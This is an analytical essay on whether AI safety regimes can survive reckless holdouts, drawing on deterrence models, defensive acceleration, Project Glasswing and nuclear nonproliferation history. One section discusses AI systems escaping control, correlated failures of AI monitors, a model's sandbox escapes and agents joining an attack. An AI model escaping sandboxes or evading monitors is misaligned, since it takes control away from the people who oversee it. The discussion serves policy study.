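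Delaney has tried to estimate the chance that deterrence would work, using the case of a Chinese threat against an American project. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three hold. He presents the figures only as his own judgments, but they show how a strategy can be unlikely to work even when each step looks plausible.

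Two papers aim instead to reduce the fear that could lead states to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes making the United States more resilient so that a rival would gain less by reaching AGI first. Such resilience is still deterrence by denial, but it does not require anyone to attack a data centre. Its weakness is that making the United States or China more resilient does little to make developers in the other country careful.

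### Evidence from models and war games

In nuclear deterrence, a worse disaster makes a first strike less attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this with a simple condition. Let V be the value of a successful first strike, π the chance that it works, I its cost and D the damage from retaliation if it fails. Striking is worthwhile only if V is greater than

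(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π.

If I is 10, D is 1,000 and the strike has a 50% chance of success, V must exceed 1,020. If D doubles to 2,000, V must exceed 2,020.

In the paper's model of a race to AGI, the size of the disaster does not affect a state's decision to deploy. Waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, so a worse catastrophe gives the state no more reason to wait. This would be true if a rival were certain to build an equally dangerous system anyway. But a state that could reliably stop its rival could make both safer by waiting and threatening sabotage. The result therefore supports having some means of stopping others, whether by threat or by treaty.

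In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a prisoners' dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the two cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Powerful new weapons, the option of striking first, and repeated play all make the rivalry worse, although repetition often helps cooperation in other settings. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse and loss of control.

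A leader could also try to remove its rival's reason to attack. In the signalling model of *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage tries to show that it won't use the advantage against its rival's sovereignty. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive conflict. Delaney doubts that such a promise could bind a state that no longer had to fear anyone. As one partial remedy, he suggests building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block attempts to create systems without this restriction.

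War games give a rough idea of how people behave under these pressures. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the AI race, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader. In the exercises that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Progress slowed on both sides, but espionage, cyberattacks and physical strikes never halted it. He admits that this is a small sample. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants in RAND exercises who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures.

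Players in a game don't risk their own cities, so these results are weak evidence of how often real leaders would attack. The results are consistent with the critics' view that sabotage is more likely to slow a rival state than to stop it. Deterrence is most promising against a large project in a country that fears war. Small or well-hidden projects are poor targets, and more projects will be small as training costs fall.

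### Companies that want profit

Companies are easier to deter than states because they answer to courts and inspectors, and their owners don't want to lose money. But governments can't rely on what companies say about their own safety practices. According to Axios, the designers of the game Intelligence Rising found that companies in the game tended to emphasize safety to governments while often neglecting it internally.

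Making companies pay for the harm they cause works badly for a weakest-link good. For the ten developers in Varian's model, the best level for the group is 90.5 percent reliability, but the tenth would choose only 50 percent. If the law makes the tenth strictly liable, it must compensate the other nine whenever the system fails, however careful it has been. The nine then lose nothing in a failure and have no reason to spend money on care. Reliability falls to zero because the lowest effort determines the result.

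If the tenth pays the same amount to the government as a fine, the nine remain careful. The tenth then aims for 95 percent, which is too high for the group, because it counts everyone's losses from a failure but not what the other nine have to spend to match its effort.

Varian's negligence rule, which sets a standard of due care, avoids both problems. The nine cannot count on compensation, because a developer that meets the standard owes them nothing. The tenth has no reason to do more than the standard requires. In this example, the rule works as long as the court can collect at least about 15 percent of the nine's losses from a negligent developer. If the court could collect only less than that, the tenth would prefer to be careless and pay.

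No court can collect even 15 percent of the damages after a civilizational catastrophe, and much smaller disasters would also leave a company owing more than it could pay. For a disaster costing $10 trillion, 15 percent is $1.5 trillion, more than all but a few companies are worth. Bankruptcy limits the penalty, so a company near failure may reasonably ignore the difference between a large accident and an enormous one.

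Governments can avoid this problem by punishing violations before any harm occurs. They can fine a company for skipping a test, suspend its licence or prosecute its executives. If inspectors would notice a missed test 90 percent of the time, a penalty of about 112 is enough to deter a company that would gain 100 by skipping it. A company can pay that, and courts will still be functioning to collect it. But courts and inspectors would still need a standard of due care for frontier AI, and someone would have to know what care is adequate to set one.

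Deterrence answers the weakest-link objection best for companies whose own governments want to deter them. If a jurisdiction welcomes a reckless company, other countries can threaten the company's foreign sales and assets. If it has neither, it is beyond the reach of their courts, and those countries have to put pressure on its government instead.

### Developers who are sincerely mistaken

The threat of a penalty cannot deter a developer from causing an accident it does not expect. Suppose the penalty for an accident is 10,000 and the developer stands to gain 100 from releasing its system. If the true risk is 10 percent, the expected penalty is 1,000, which should be more than enough to deter the release. But a developer that puts the risk at 0.1 percent expects to lose only 10, so it releases the system.

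The decision to run a risky project is different, because the developer knows when it is making that decision. A law can, for example, forbid training above a certain size without outside evaluation and punish violators whether or not an accident follows. Even a developer that is completely confident in its system may comply, because the threat of punishment depends on how likely it thinks it is to get caught, not on how dangerous it thinks the system is.

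Such a penalty can also reduce the unilateralist's curse. In the four-agent example of Bostrom and colleagues, raising each agent's threshold for acting from 0 to 1 cut the chance of a harmful launch from about half to 9 percent. A law can raise the threshold by the same amount by imposing an expected penalty equal to one unit of the initiative's value, since each agent must weigh the penalty against the good it hopes to do. Agents who know the law then don't need to do the Bayesian calculation.

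Hendrycks and Khoja use similar reasoning for states. They would tie the threat of sabotage to the most dangerous methods, especially intelligence recursion, so that a state convinced it could control the process would still have a reason to choose a safer method. This works only if those making the threat know which methods are dangerous. If every government shares the developer's mistake, as in Bostrom's case of a danger that nobody suspects, none will forbid the project.

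### People who want destruction

The people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" want to destroy civilization, so they count the catastrophe as a gain. Fines and prison matter little to someone who expects the legal system to disappear, and even death is no penalty for someone willing to die. F is therefore close to zero in the condition for punishment, and no chance of detection is high enough to deter them.

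Retaliation also requires a target. A government can threaten to bomb a rival's data centre, but it may not know where a small group is working, or even in which country, until after an attack. If the group uses an open-weight model on ordinary hardware, it may not depend on any facility that another state could threaten.

Denial has some effect even on people who want mass death, because they may abandon a plan that seems likely to fail. But they may then turn to another method, so the benefit depends on whether the alternatives are less destructive.

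Most of the people and companies around would-be attackers can still be deterred. A supplier of laboratory materials or rented computing power usually wants to stay in business, and a government that tolerates a violent group usually wants to avoid sanctions or war. Threats against these helpers make a plot harder and give someone a reason to report it. Such threats work less well when plots need fewer helpers, and cheap, capable AI tends to reduce the number needed. Bostrom therefore proposes preventive policing, rather than larger threats, to deal with the apocalyptic residual.

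## Defending against the attempts that get through

No threat will deter someone who wants to destroy civilization, but good defences may still make the attempt fail. This reply to the weakest-link objection accepts that some developers will be reckless and some users malicious, but denies that any one of them decides what happens to everybody else. If a company in the tenth jurisdiction releases a system that helps a small group make a pathogen, the other nine may still detect the outbreak early and stop it from spreading, so that civilization survives even if many people die.

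Defensive capacity is society's ability to block, contain or recover from harmful uses and failures of AI. Suppose that each of N actors has a probability p of doing something in a given year that would cause a catastrophe in an undefended world, and that defences fail with probability f. The annual risk is then

1 − (1 − pf)^N.

With fifty actors, p at 1 percent and f at 10 percent, the risk is 4.9 percent, compared with 39.5 percent without defences. Rules that reach all fifty actors and are 90 percent effective also bring the risk to 4.9 percent. Good defences can therefore reduce the risk as much as universal rules, and they work even if the holdout doesn't consent and nobody knows who the holdout is.

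The formula underestimates the risk from determined attackers, who can try again. If defences stop 90 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, seven attempts have a 52 percent chance of producing at least one success. Stopping 99 percent lowers that chance to 7 percent.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes where defences can intervene once a capability has spread. Its example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access. The company can keep staff contact details private (avoidance), train people to recognize such emails (defence) and plant misleading documents among its files so that stolen information is worth less (remedy). If each layer stops half of what reaches it, one attempt in eight does its full damage. Remedies are of little use against irreversible harm,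 however, so protection against a catastrophe depends mostly on avoidance and defence.

### When one good defender is enough

Designing a defence is often a best-shot good. One laboratory can develop a vaccine for the whole world, and one programmer can write a software patch that protects everyone who uses the program.

Once developed, a patch still protects only the computers on which someone installs it, and an intruder who enters a network through its one unpatched machine may be able to reach the rest. Security inside that network is again a weakest-link good, because it depends on whoever has the least money or attention to spare. The problem is milder between separate networks, because damage to one company need not spread to others unless they rely on it for something essential, such as electricity.

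Vaccination depends less on everyone taking part. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once more than two-thirds of people are immune. People who refuse the vaccine endanger themselves and their neighbours, but they don't undo everyone else's protection.

Varian also models a contest between a defender and an attacker, in which the chance that the system fails depends on the difference between their efforts. Each unit of effort costs the defender c and the attacker d. The defender gains v if the system works, and the attacker gains w if it fails. If c/v is less than d/w, the attacker gives up, and the defender spends just enough to deter further attacks. If c/v is greater, the defender has to spend as much as it can while the attacker keeps attacking.

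For example, suppose that each unit of effort costs each side 1 and that a hospital values its computer system at 100, so its ratio of cost to value is 0.01. A thief who hopes to gain 20 has a higher ratio, 0.05, and gives up. An attacker who values destroying the system at 200 has a lower ratio, 0.005, and keeps attacking. Cheaper AI lowers costs for both sides. If it lowers them equally, the outcome doesn't change, but if attackers get the savings first, a defender that was safe may become vulnerable.

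### The adaptation buffer

Defenders usually have a chance to benefit from new AI capabilities before attackers do, because the most capable models appear at a few large companies before similar ones become widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer, during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

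Toner would rather use the buffer than try to keep a dangerous capability scarce forever. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, and would still miss some people. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, she expects permanent restrictions on AI to become more intrusive as capabilities get cheaper.

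Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how long the defence takes to deploy. Open-weight models lag the frontier by about four to seven months on the main measurements. If deployment starts on the day a capability first appears, a defence that takes three months is ready one to four months before the capability spreads, while one that takes twelve months is five to eight months late.

Toner suggests that companies could lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open-weight equivalents, and researchers could lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities before any model has them. Six months' warning would extend the buffer to between ten and thirteen months, so the twelve-month defence would be at most two months late. But forecasts can fail. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* notes that developers may discover some dangerous capabilities only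 after releasing a model, when part of the buffer has already passed.

Dangers may also arrive faster than defenders can deal with them. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every six months, and each one spreads seven months after it appears but takes twelve months to defend against. Society would then be exposed to some danger for five months out of every six. Toner accepts that her strategy could fail in this way if progress is very fast, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

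### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to build defences well before any particular danger appears. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without handing more power to a central authority. His examples include air filters, vaccines that anyone can make from published instructions, and more secure software.

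Buterin thinks defence and decentralization support each other. He argues that when attacking is easy, people either live under a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who then stays in charge permanently, and that easy defence removes the need for a protector. He adds that a central authority can itself be a source of danger, and blames centralized judgment for the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid-19 is airborne. If he is right, better defences offer a way to avoid choosing between a reckless developer and a tyrannical enforcer.

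Buterin found the criticism from people who worry about AI safety most compelling. They said society could build all these defenses if it had fifty years, but superintelligence might be only about six years away, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work. His preferred answer is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it.

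If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week. A cut that large would give defenders far more time than the present lag does, but it would have to reach nearly every large AI cluster in the world, including those of governments that objected. Even a leading advocate of decentralized defence therefore wants nearly universal coverage in an emergency.

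### Early access for cyber defenders

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about fifty organizations private access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*, the partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said defenders should prepare for such capabilities to be widely available in 6, 12 or 24 months.

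The model found flaws quickly. By May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By October it was claiming at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and includes flaws that haven't been fixed.

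Repairs have been much slower, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time. In June the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws.

The gap has since widened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November and counted 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Some findings were also wrong or trivial. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

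VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, probably undercounts the project's repairs. The ledger appears to cover only Anthropic's scans of open-source software, so it leaves out repairs that partners such as Mozilla made to their own products. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Companies that own their code can fix it faster. According to Anthropic, customers using a less capable public model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The shortage of repairs is therefore partly due to a lack of paid staff, and a government or a rich company could pay for more without any treaty.

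Users still have to install the patches. Under the software industry's usual convention, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, which would use up about three-quarters of a four-month buffer. Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, as Epoch AI confirmed by testing GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes. So the best-shot part of the defence can succeed while slow installation leaves people exposed.

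VulnCheck found evidence of attacks using only 2 of the 442 published flaws that it attributes to Anthropic. This may be because defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or because most of the flaws were never much use to attackers, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

Giving defenders early access creates another weak link, because their tools can also be used to attack. In October Anthropic began offering vetted organizations three levels of access with progressively fewer safeguards. In a test of 50 cyber tasks reported by The Hacker News, the safeguards at the basic level blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on 46. At the next level, for teams authorized to simulate attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The programme is therefore only as safe as the least trustworthy or worst-protected organization with this second level of access.

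### Slowing a pandemic

Toner thinks the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens has already begun. She cites OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. The laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 found no clear benefit to novices, so the warning may have come before the models could give such help, which is when defenders need it.

Screening is meant to stop an attack before anyone is infected. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous pathogen, and governments can restrict some laboratory equipment. These controls work even if everyone has the necessary knowledge. But screening, like restraint among chip suppliers, is a weakest-link good. Toner recommends building on the screening rules in President Biden's revoked AI order.

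If screening fails, the response can't start until someone detects the outbreak. Toner recommends more disease monitoring, and AI could help with it. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) describes systems that learn to recognize normal activity and attacks, including malicious DNA designs, and flag anything suspicious. Early detection in one country helps every other country, but an outbreak that starts where nobody is monitoring can spread abroad before anyone detects it.

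Scientists can't develop a vaccine against an unknown pathogen until they have identified the pathogen. The first Covid-19 vaccines to complete large trials received authorization about eleven months after researchers published the virus's genome. Sharma, in *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, attributes that record speed to decades of earlier work on vaccines, coronaviruses and mRNA technology. A vaccine against a less familiar pathogen might take longer. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership that funds vaccine development, wants vaccines ready within 100 days after a new threat is identified. The G7 and G20 have endorsed the goal, according to the historian Adam Tooze, but nobody has yet achieved it in a pandemic.

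Even in 100 days, an unchecked outbreak that doubles every week would grow from a hundred cases to about two million. If masks, clean air and isolation lengthened the doubling time to three weeks, it would reach about 2,700. These measures work against many airborne diseases, so governments can prepare them during the buffer without knowing which pathogen to expect. Stockpiling masks might take months, but improving the ventilation of most buildings would probably take years.

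Protection of this kind does not need everyone to cooperate. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 in which most buildings already filter their air and pocket devices detect the virus. About 60 percent of people follow their devices' advice to wear masks or stay home, and the outbreak ends within two months. A real epidemic would also die out once each case led to fewer than one more on average, even if a large minority ignored the advice.

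### Could AI systems contain another AI system?

Toner does not extend her argument to AI systems that escape human control. She writes that people have long experience adapting to new weapons in the hands of criminals, but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Whether other AI systems could contain such a machine depends largely on which developer loses control of it.

Suppose a careless developer several months behind the frontier loses control of its system. The system would have to find chips to run on while avoiding detection. Leading companies could openly run more capable models against it, in far greater numbers and with governments' help. *Increased Compute Efficiency* similarly argues that large developers can defend against misuse by running more or faster copies, even when their models are only slightly better. The defending systems could succeed even if the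 escaped one outperformed them at some tasks, because they might only need to notice unusual activity in time for people to disconnect the machines involved.

This is a good answer to the fear that the least careful of many developers will decide everyone's fate, but only if that developer is also behind the leader. If the leader loses control of its own system, no better system exists to contain it. There may also be no buffer, because the first system with the dangerous capability is itself the threat.

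The defending systems also have to be trustworthy. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can reliably set an AI system's goals, a defender may have the wrong goals too. The best current defenders give some grounds for concern. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2, released in November, finds flaws better than its predecessor and is less inclined to break out of sandboxes, the isolated environments developers use for testing (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). That is an improvement, but a system used for defense should not try to escape at all.

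As with regulators, adding monitors helps only if they fail independently. If three monitors each miss 10 percent of dangerous acts, the chance that all three miss the same one is 0.1 percent. If there is also a 5 percent chance of a shared flaw that makes all three fail, the chance that all three miss an act rises to about 5.1 percent. Copies of one model are likely to share flaws, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face together. Supporters of AI defence can answer that monitors should come from different developers and include older, weaker models that people understand better. This would reduce the problem, but developers use similar data and methods, and an old model may not recognize what a much more capable one is doing.

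Heavy reliance on AI guards could also cause a slower loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues describe institutions that hand decisions to AI because it makes them more efficiently, and then need AI auditors because people can no longer follow the work. They suggest requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions and giving agencies the power to remove harmful AI systems from important positions. Both measures have to be in place while people still have enough authority to enforce them.

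### Harms that favour the attacker

Some attacks may remain easier than defence however long defenders have to prepare, whether four months or ten years. *Increased Compute Efficiency* gives the example of a very good model for predicting protein behaviour, which still might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. A technology may also reach a limit beyond which better models make no practical difference. Attackers can then catch up completely, and the outcome depends on whether the technology itself favours attack or defence.

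One answer is that defenders can use a different technology from the attacker's. An air filter can remove a pathogen even if the disease it causes has no cure, and a hospital with backup power can keep running after an attack on the electricity grid. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, from obtaining materials to causing mass harm, so an advantage at one stage may not be enough. This answer is strong for cyberattacks, since people can repair software and restore services. It is weaker for pandemics, because most of the physical defences that might be sufficient don't exist yet.

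The International Center for Law & Economics expects the defence of AI systems to resemble cybersecurity or fraud prevention more than nuclear nonproliferation. That seems right for most misuse. For example, Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, but the bank would have survived the loss. Banks put up with some fraud because each loss is limited, whereas the weakest-link objection concerns harms so large that nobody can accept even one.

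*Increased Compute Efficiency* advises governments to watch closely for capabilities that give attackers a lasting advantage and to prepare ways to restrict their spread. Toner also supports limited, targeted delays. Such restrictions have to bind everyone who could develop or publish the capability, so universal coverage is needed again. But a short list of capabilities that nobody can defend against would be much easier to agree on than rules for all frontier AI.

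## How nuclear nonproliferation coped with states that stayed outside

Nobody can reliably defend a country against nuclear weapons, so governments have tried since the 1960s to limit how many states have them. They have never persuaded every state to take part, and four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside the main treaty. Even so, nuclear weapons have spread much less than people once feared. Nuclear nonproliferation is therefore the best historical test of whether a safety regime can survive holdouts.

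### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It divides members into two classes (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, 2026). The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

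In return, the treaty recognizes every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises help with it. All members, including the five with weapons, must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

| State | First test | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Original member |
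| Russia | 1949 | Original member (as the Soviet Union) |
| Britain | 1952 | Original member |
| France | 1960 | Joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Joined in 1992 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined |

The usual count of 191 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty includes North Korea, because the other members have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid. South Sudan, which has no nuclear weapons, has not joined the treaty, as The Conversation's *A new nuclear arms race is accelerating* (2026) points out.

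India objected from the start that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to everyone else. To join, India would have to give up its arsenal first, because admitting it as a nuclear-weapon state would require an amendment that any of the five could block.

Some holdouts eventually joined the treaty. France and China joined after more than twenty years. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them, joined in 1991 and revealed the programme two years later. Argentina and Brazil, which had run rival nuclear programmes, joined in 1995 and 1998. Other countries could wait for these governments to change their minds because none of the holdouts used a nuclear weapon in the meantime.

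### Kennedy's warning

On 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four. He could imagine "15 or 20 or 25 nations" having the weapons in the 1970s, as Gard recalls in *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (2012). More than sixty years later, nine states have them. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) reports that these states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 percent of them American or Russian.

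Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so his figures were a warning rather than a careful forecast. The gap between the 25 nuclear-armed states he mentioned and today's nine probably exaggerates what nonproliferation policy achieved. But his fear was reasonable, since Sweden, Switzerland and several other countries had studied building a bomb.

If each nuclear-armed state had an independent 0.1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war in any year, nine such states would produce a 36 percent chance of at least one war over fifty years, and 25 would produce a 71 percent chance. The 0.1 percent is invented, and real nuclear states are not equally dangerous. Still, a regime that failed to stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could have roughly halved the risk of nuclear war by keeping sixteen others from getting nuclear weapons.

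### Suppliers close ranks

In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, on the understanding that India would use it only for peaceful purposes. India had not signed the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty.

Seven supplier countries began meeting in London the next year and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed not to sell sensitive equipment or material unless the buyer accepted safeguards on it and promised not to use it for explosives. France, which had not joined the NPT, took part and so helped enforce an arrangement narrower than the treaty. The group now has 48 members. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and it decides by consensus.

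Pressure on suppliers closed off the easiest routes to a bomb. In the 1970s France abandoned deals to supply South Korea and Pakistan with plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Pakistan still built a bomb, but by a slower route that required it to buy or make thousands of separate parts.

For years the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed sales to countries that accepted safeguards only on the imported facility. India, Pakistan and Israel all have such arrangements. In Israel, inspectors visit a small American-supplied research reactor at Soreq but not the reactor at Dimona, which most experts believe made the plutonium for Israel's weapons. In Pakistan, they visit power reactors but not the uranium-enrichment plant at Kahuta. These safeguards stop a government from putting a particular import to military use, but they do not limit its arsenal. The imports may even help it build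 weapons indirectly, because a country that imports fuel for its power stations can save its own uranium for bombs.

In 1992 the group agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. Eighteen years had passed since India's test.

### India's exemption

The United States later came to want India as a partner, partly to balance China. In September 2008, after American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the 1992 requirement. India separated its civilian facilities from its military ones and put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under permanent safeguards. It also promised to continue its voluntary halt to testing and to follow the group's export rules.

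India accepted more inspection and better export controls, which it might never have done if its only choices had been joining the NPT or isolation. But it kept its weapons and left eight power reactors outside safeguards, and it can use imported uranium in the civilian reactors. India also gained access to nuclear trade while keeping its weapons, although other countries had given up the option of a bomb to qualify for that trade.

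Other governments soon used the exemption to justify their own conduct. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. China sold Pakistan more reactors anyway, claiming that an older agreement allowed the sale. Pakistan also blocked talks on a treaty to end production of material for bombs, arguing that the exemption would let India expand its arsenal. An exception that brings a useful holdout partly into the regime can therefore make the next holdout harder to persuade.

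### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in the Netherlands in 1972 with a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. Enrichment raises the share of the rare type of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Urenco uses centrifuges, cylinders that spin very fast, to separate this rare type from the common one. Khan helped translate technical documents, copied designs and learned which companies made the parts.

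After India's nuclear test, Abdul Qadeer Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 and was soon running the enrichment project at Kahuta. Export rules covered whole centrifuges but few of their components, so Pakistani buyers ordered tubes, valves, magnets and power supplies separately from European firms. The American government knew about the project, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces and stopped pressing Pakistan hard on the issue. By the late 1980s Pakistan could probably make a nuclear weapon.

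Khan's suppliers then found other customers. In 1987 members of the network sold centrifuge drawings and parts to Iran at a meeting in Dubai. In the 1990s North Korea obtained centrifuges and designs, possibly in exchange for missile technology, although Pakistan has denied such a trade. Libya, the most ambitious customer, began ordering a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges in 1997 and also received drawings for a bomb.

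By then much of the manufacturing took place outside Pakistan. A Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts, Turkish workshops supplied motors and electronics, and a South African company built the piping. Swiss and German engineers advised, and a businessman in Dubai arranged shipments under false descriptions. Malaysia, Turkey, South Africa, Switzerland, Germany and the United Arab Emirates all belonged to the NPT, and so did Libya and Iran.

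American and British intelligence agencies had been watching the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network for several years and had recruited at least one informant in it. In October 2003 they arranged for a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to divert to Italy, where officials removed centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. Libya announced in December that it would give up its weapons programmes. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said that the government had not authorized his sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan directly, and how much its army knew is still disputed.

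The exposure of Khan's network came too late to undo most of the damage. Libya handed over its equipment, but Iran built its first enrichment plants around a version of the centrifuge that Khan had copied at Urenco. North Korea showed American visitors a working centrifuge plant in 2010. Investigators also found weapon designs on Swiss members' computers. The Swiss government destroyed the files it had seized, but nobody could be sure how many other copies existed.

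This history supports the weakest-link objection in one important respect. The worst effect of tolerating a holdout may be that it passes its technology to other states. Pakistan's own arsenal frightened mainly India, but technology from Pakistan helped three other governments, all hostile to the United States, work towards a bomb.

The case gives less support to the objection's remedy. Most of the factories, shippers and engineers were in countries that had already joined the treaty, and the network survived for sixteen years because those countries had weak export laws or did not enforce them. Pakistan's signature might have made little difference without better policing in Malaysia, Dubai and Switzerland. Nearly every country had joined the treaty, but some lacked the means or the will to stop a private smuggler.

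### Searching ships and binding every state

A navy that caught a suspicious shipment could still lack the legal authority to keep it. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen and had to let it go, because the sale broke no law. The United States responded in May 2003 with the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose participants promise to stop and search suspicious cargo under the laws they already have. More than a hundred states have joined. Panama and Liberia, where many of the world's ships are registered, have separate agreements with the United States that speed up permission to board.

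The Proliferation Security Initiative has no headquarters, budget or inspectors, and China and India have stayed out. American officials have disagreed about whether the seizure from the BBC China was part of it. But smugglers need ports and ships from many countries, so a coalition can obstruct them without including every government, although they can send digital files without a ship.

The UN Security Council went further on 28 April 2004 with Resolution 1540. It requires every state to ban private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to secure related materials and to control exports. The Council used its power to bind all UN members, so the resolution applies to India, Israel and Pakistan without their signature. Pakistan, which had a seat on the Council that year, voted for it.

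Resolution 1540 is the closest that nonproliferation has come to universal coverage, and it is highly decentralized. Each state writes and enforces its own laws. A committee collects their reports, but it cannot inspect a factory or punish a government that does nothing. As a result, enforcement varies enormously even though every state has the same legal duty. The resolution also does not restrict governments' own arsenals, which made it acceptable to the five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear powers with a veto.

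### Sanctions and security guarantees

Sanctions have a mixed record because governments often want something else from the country they are punishing. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, resumed it two years later because of the war in Afghanistan, and cut it again in 1990 after Soviet troops had left. It imposed new sanctions on India and Pakistan when both tested weapons in 1998, then lifted most of them within about three years. North Korea has conducted five more tests since the Security Council first imposed sanctions over its 2006 test.

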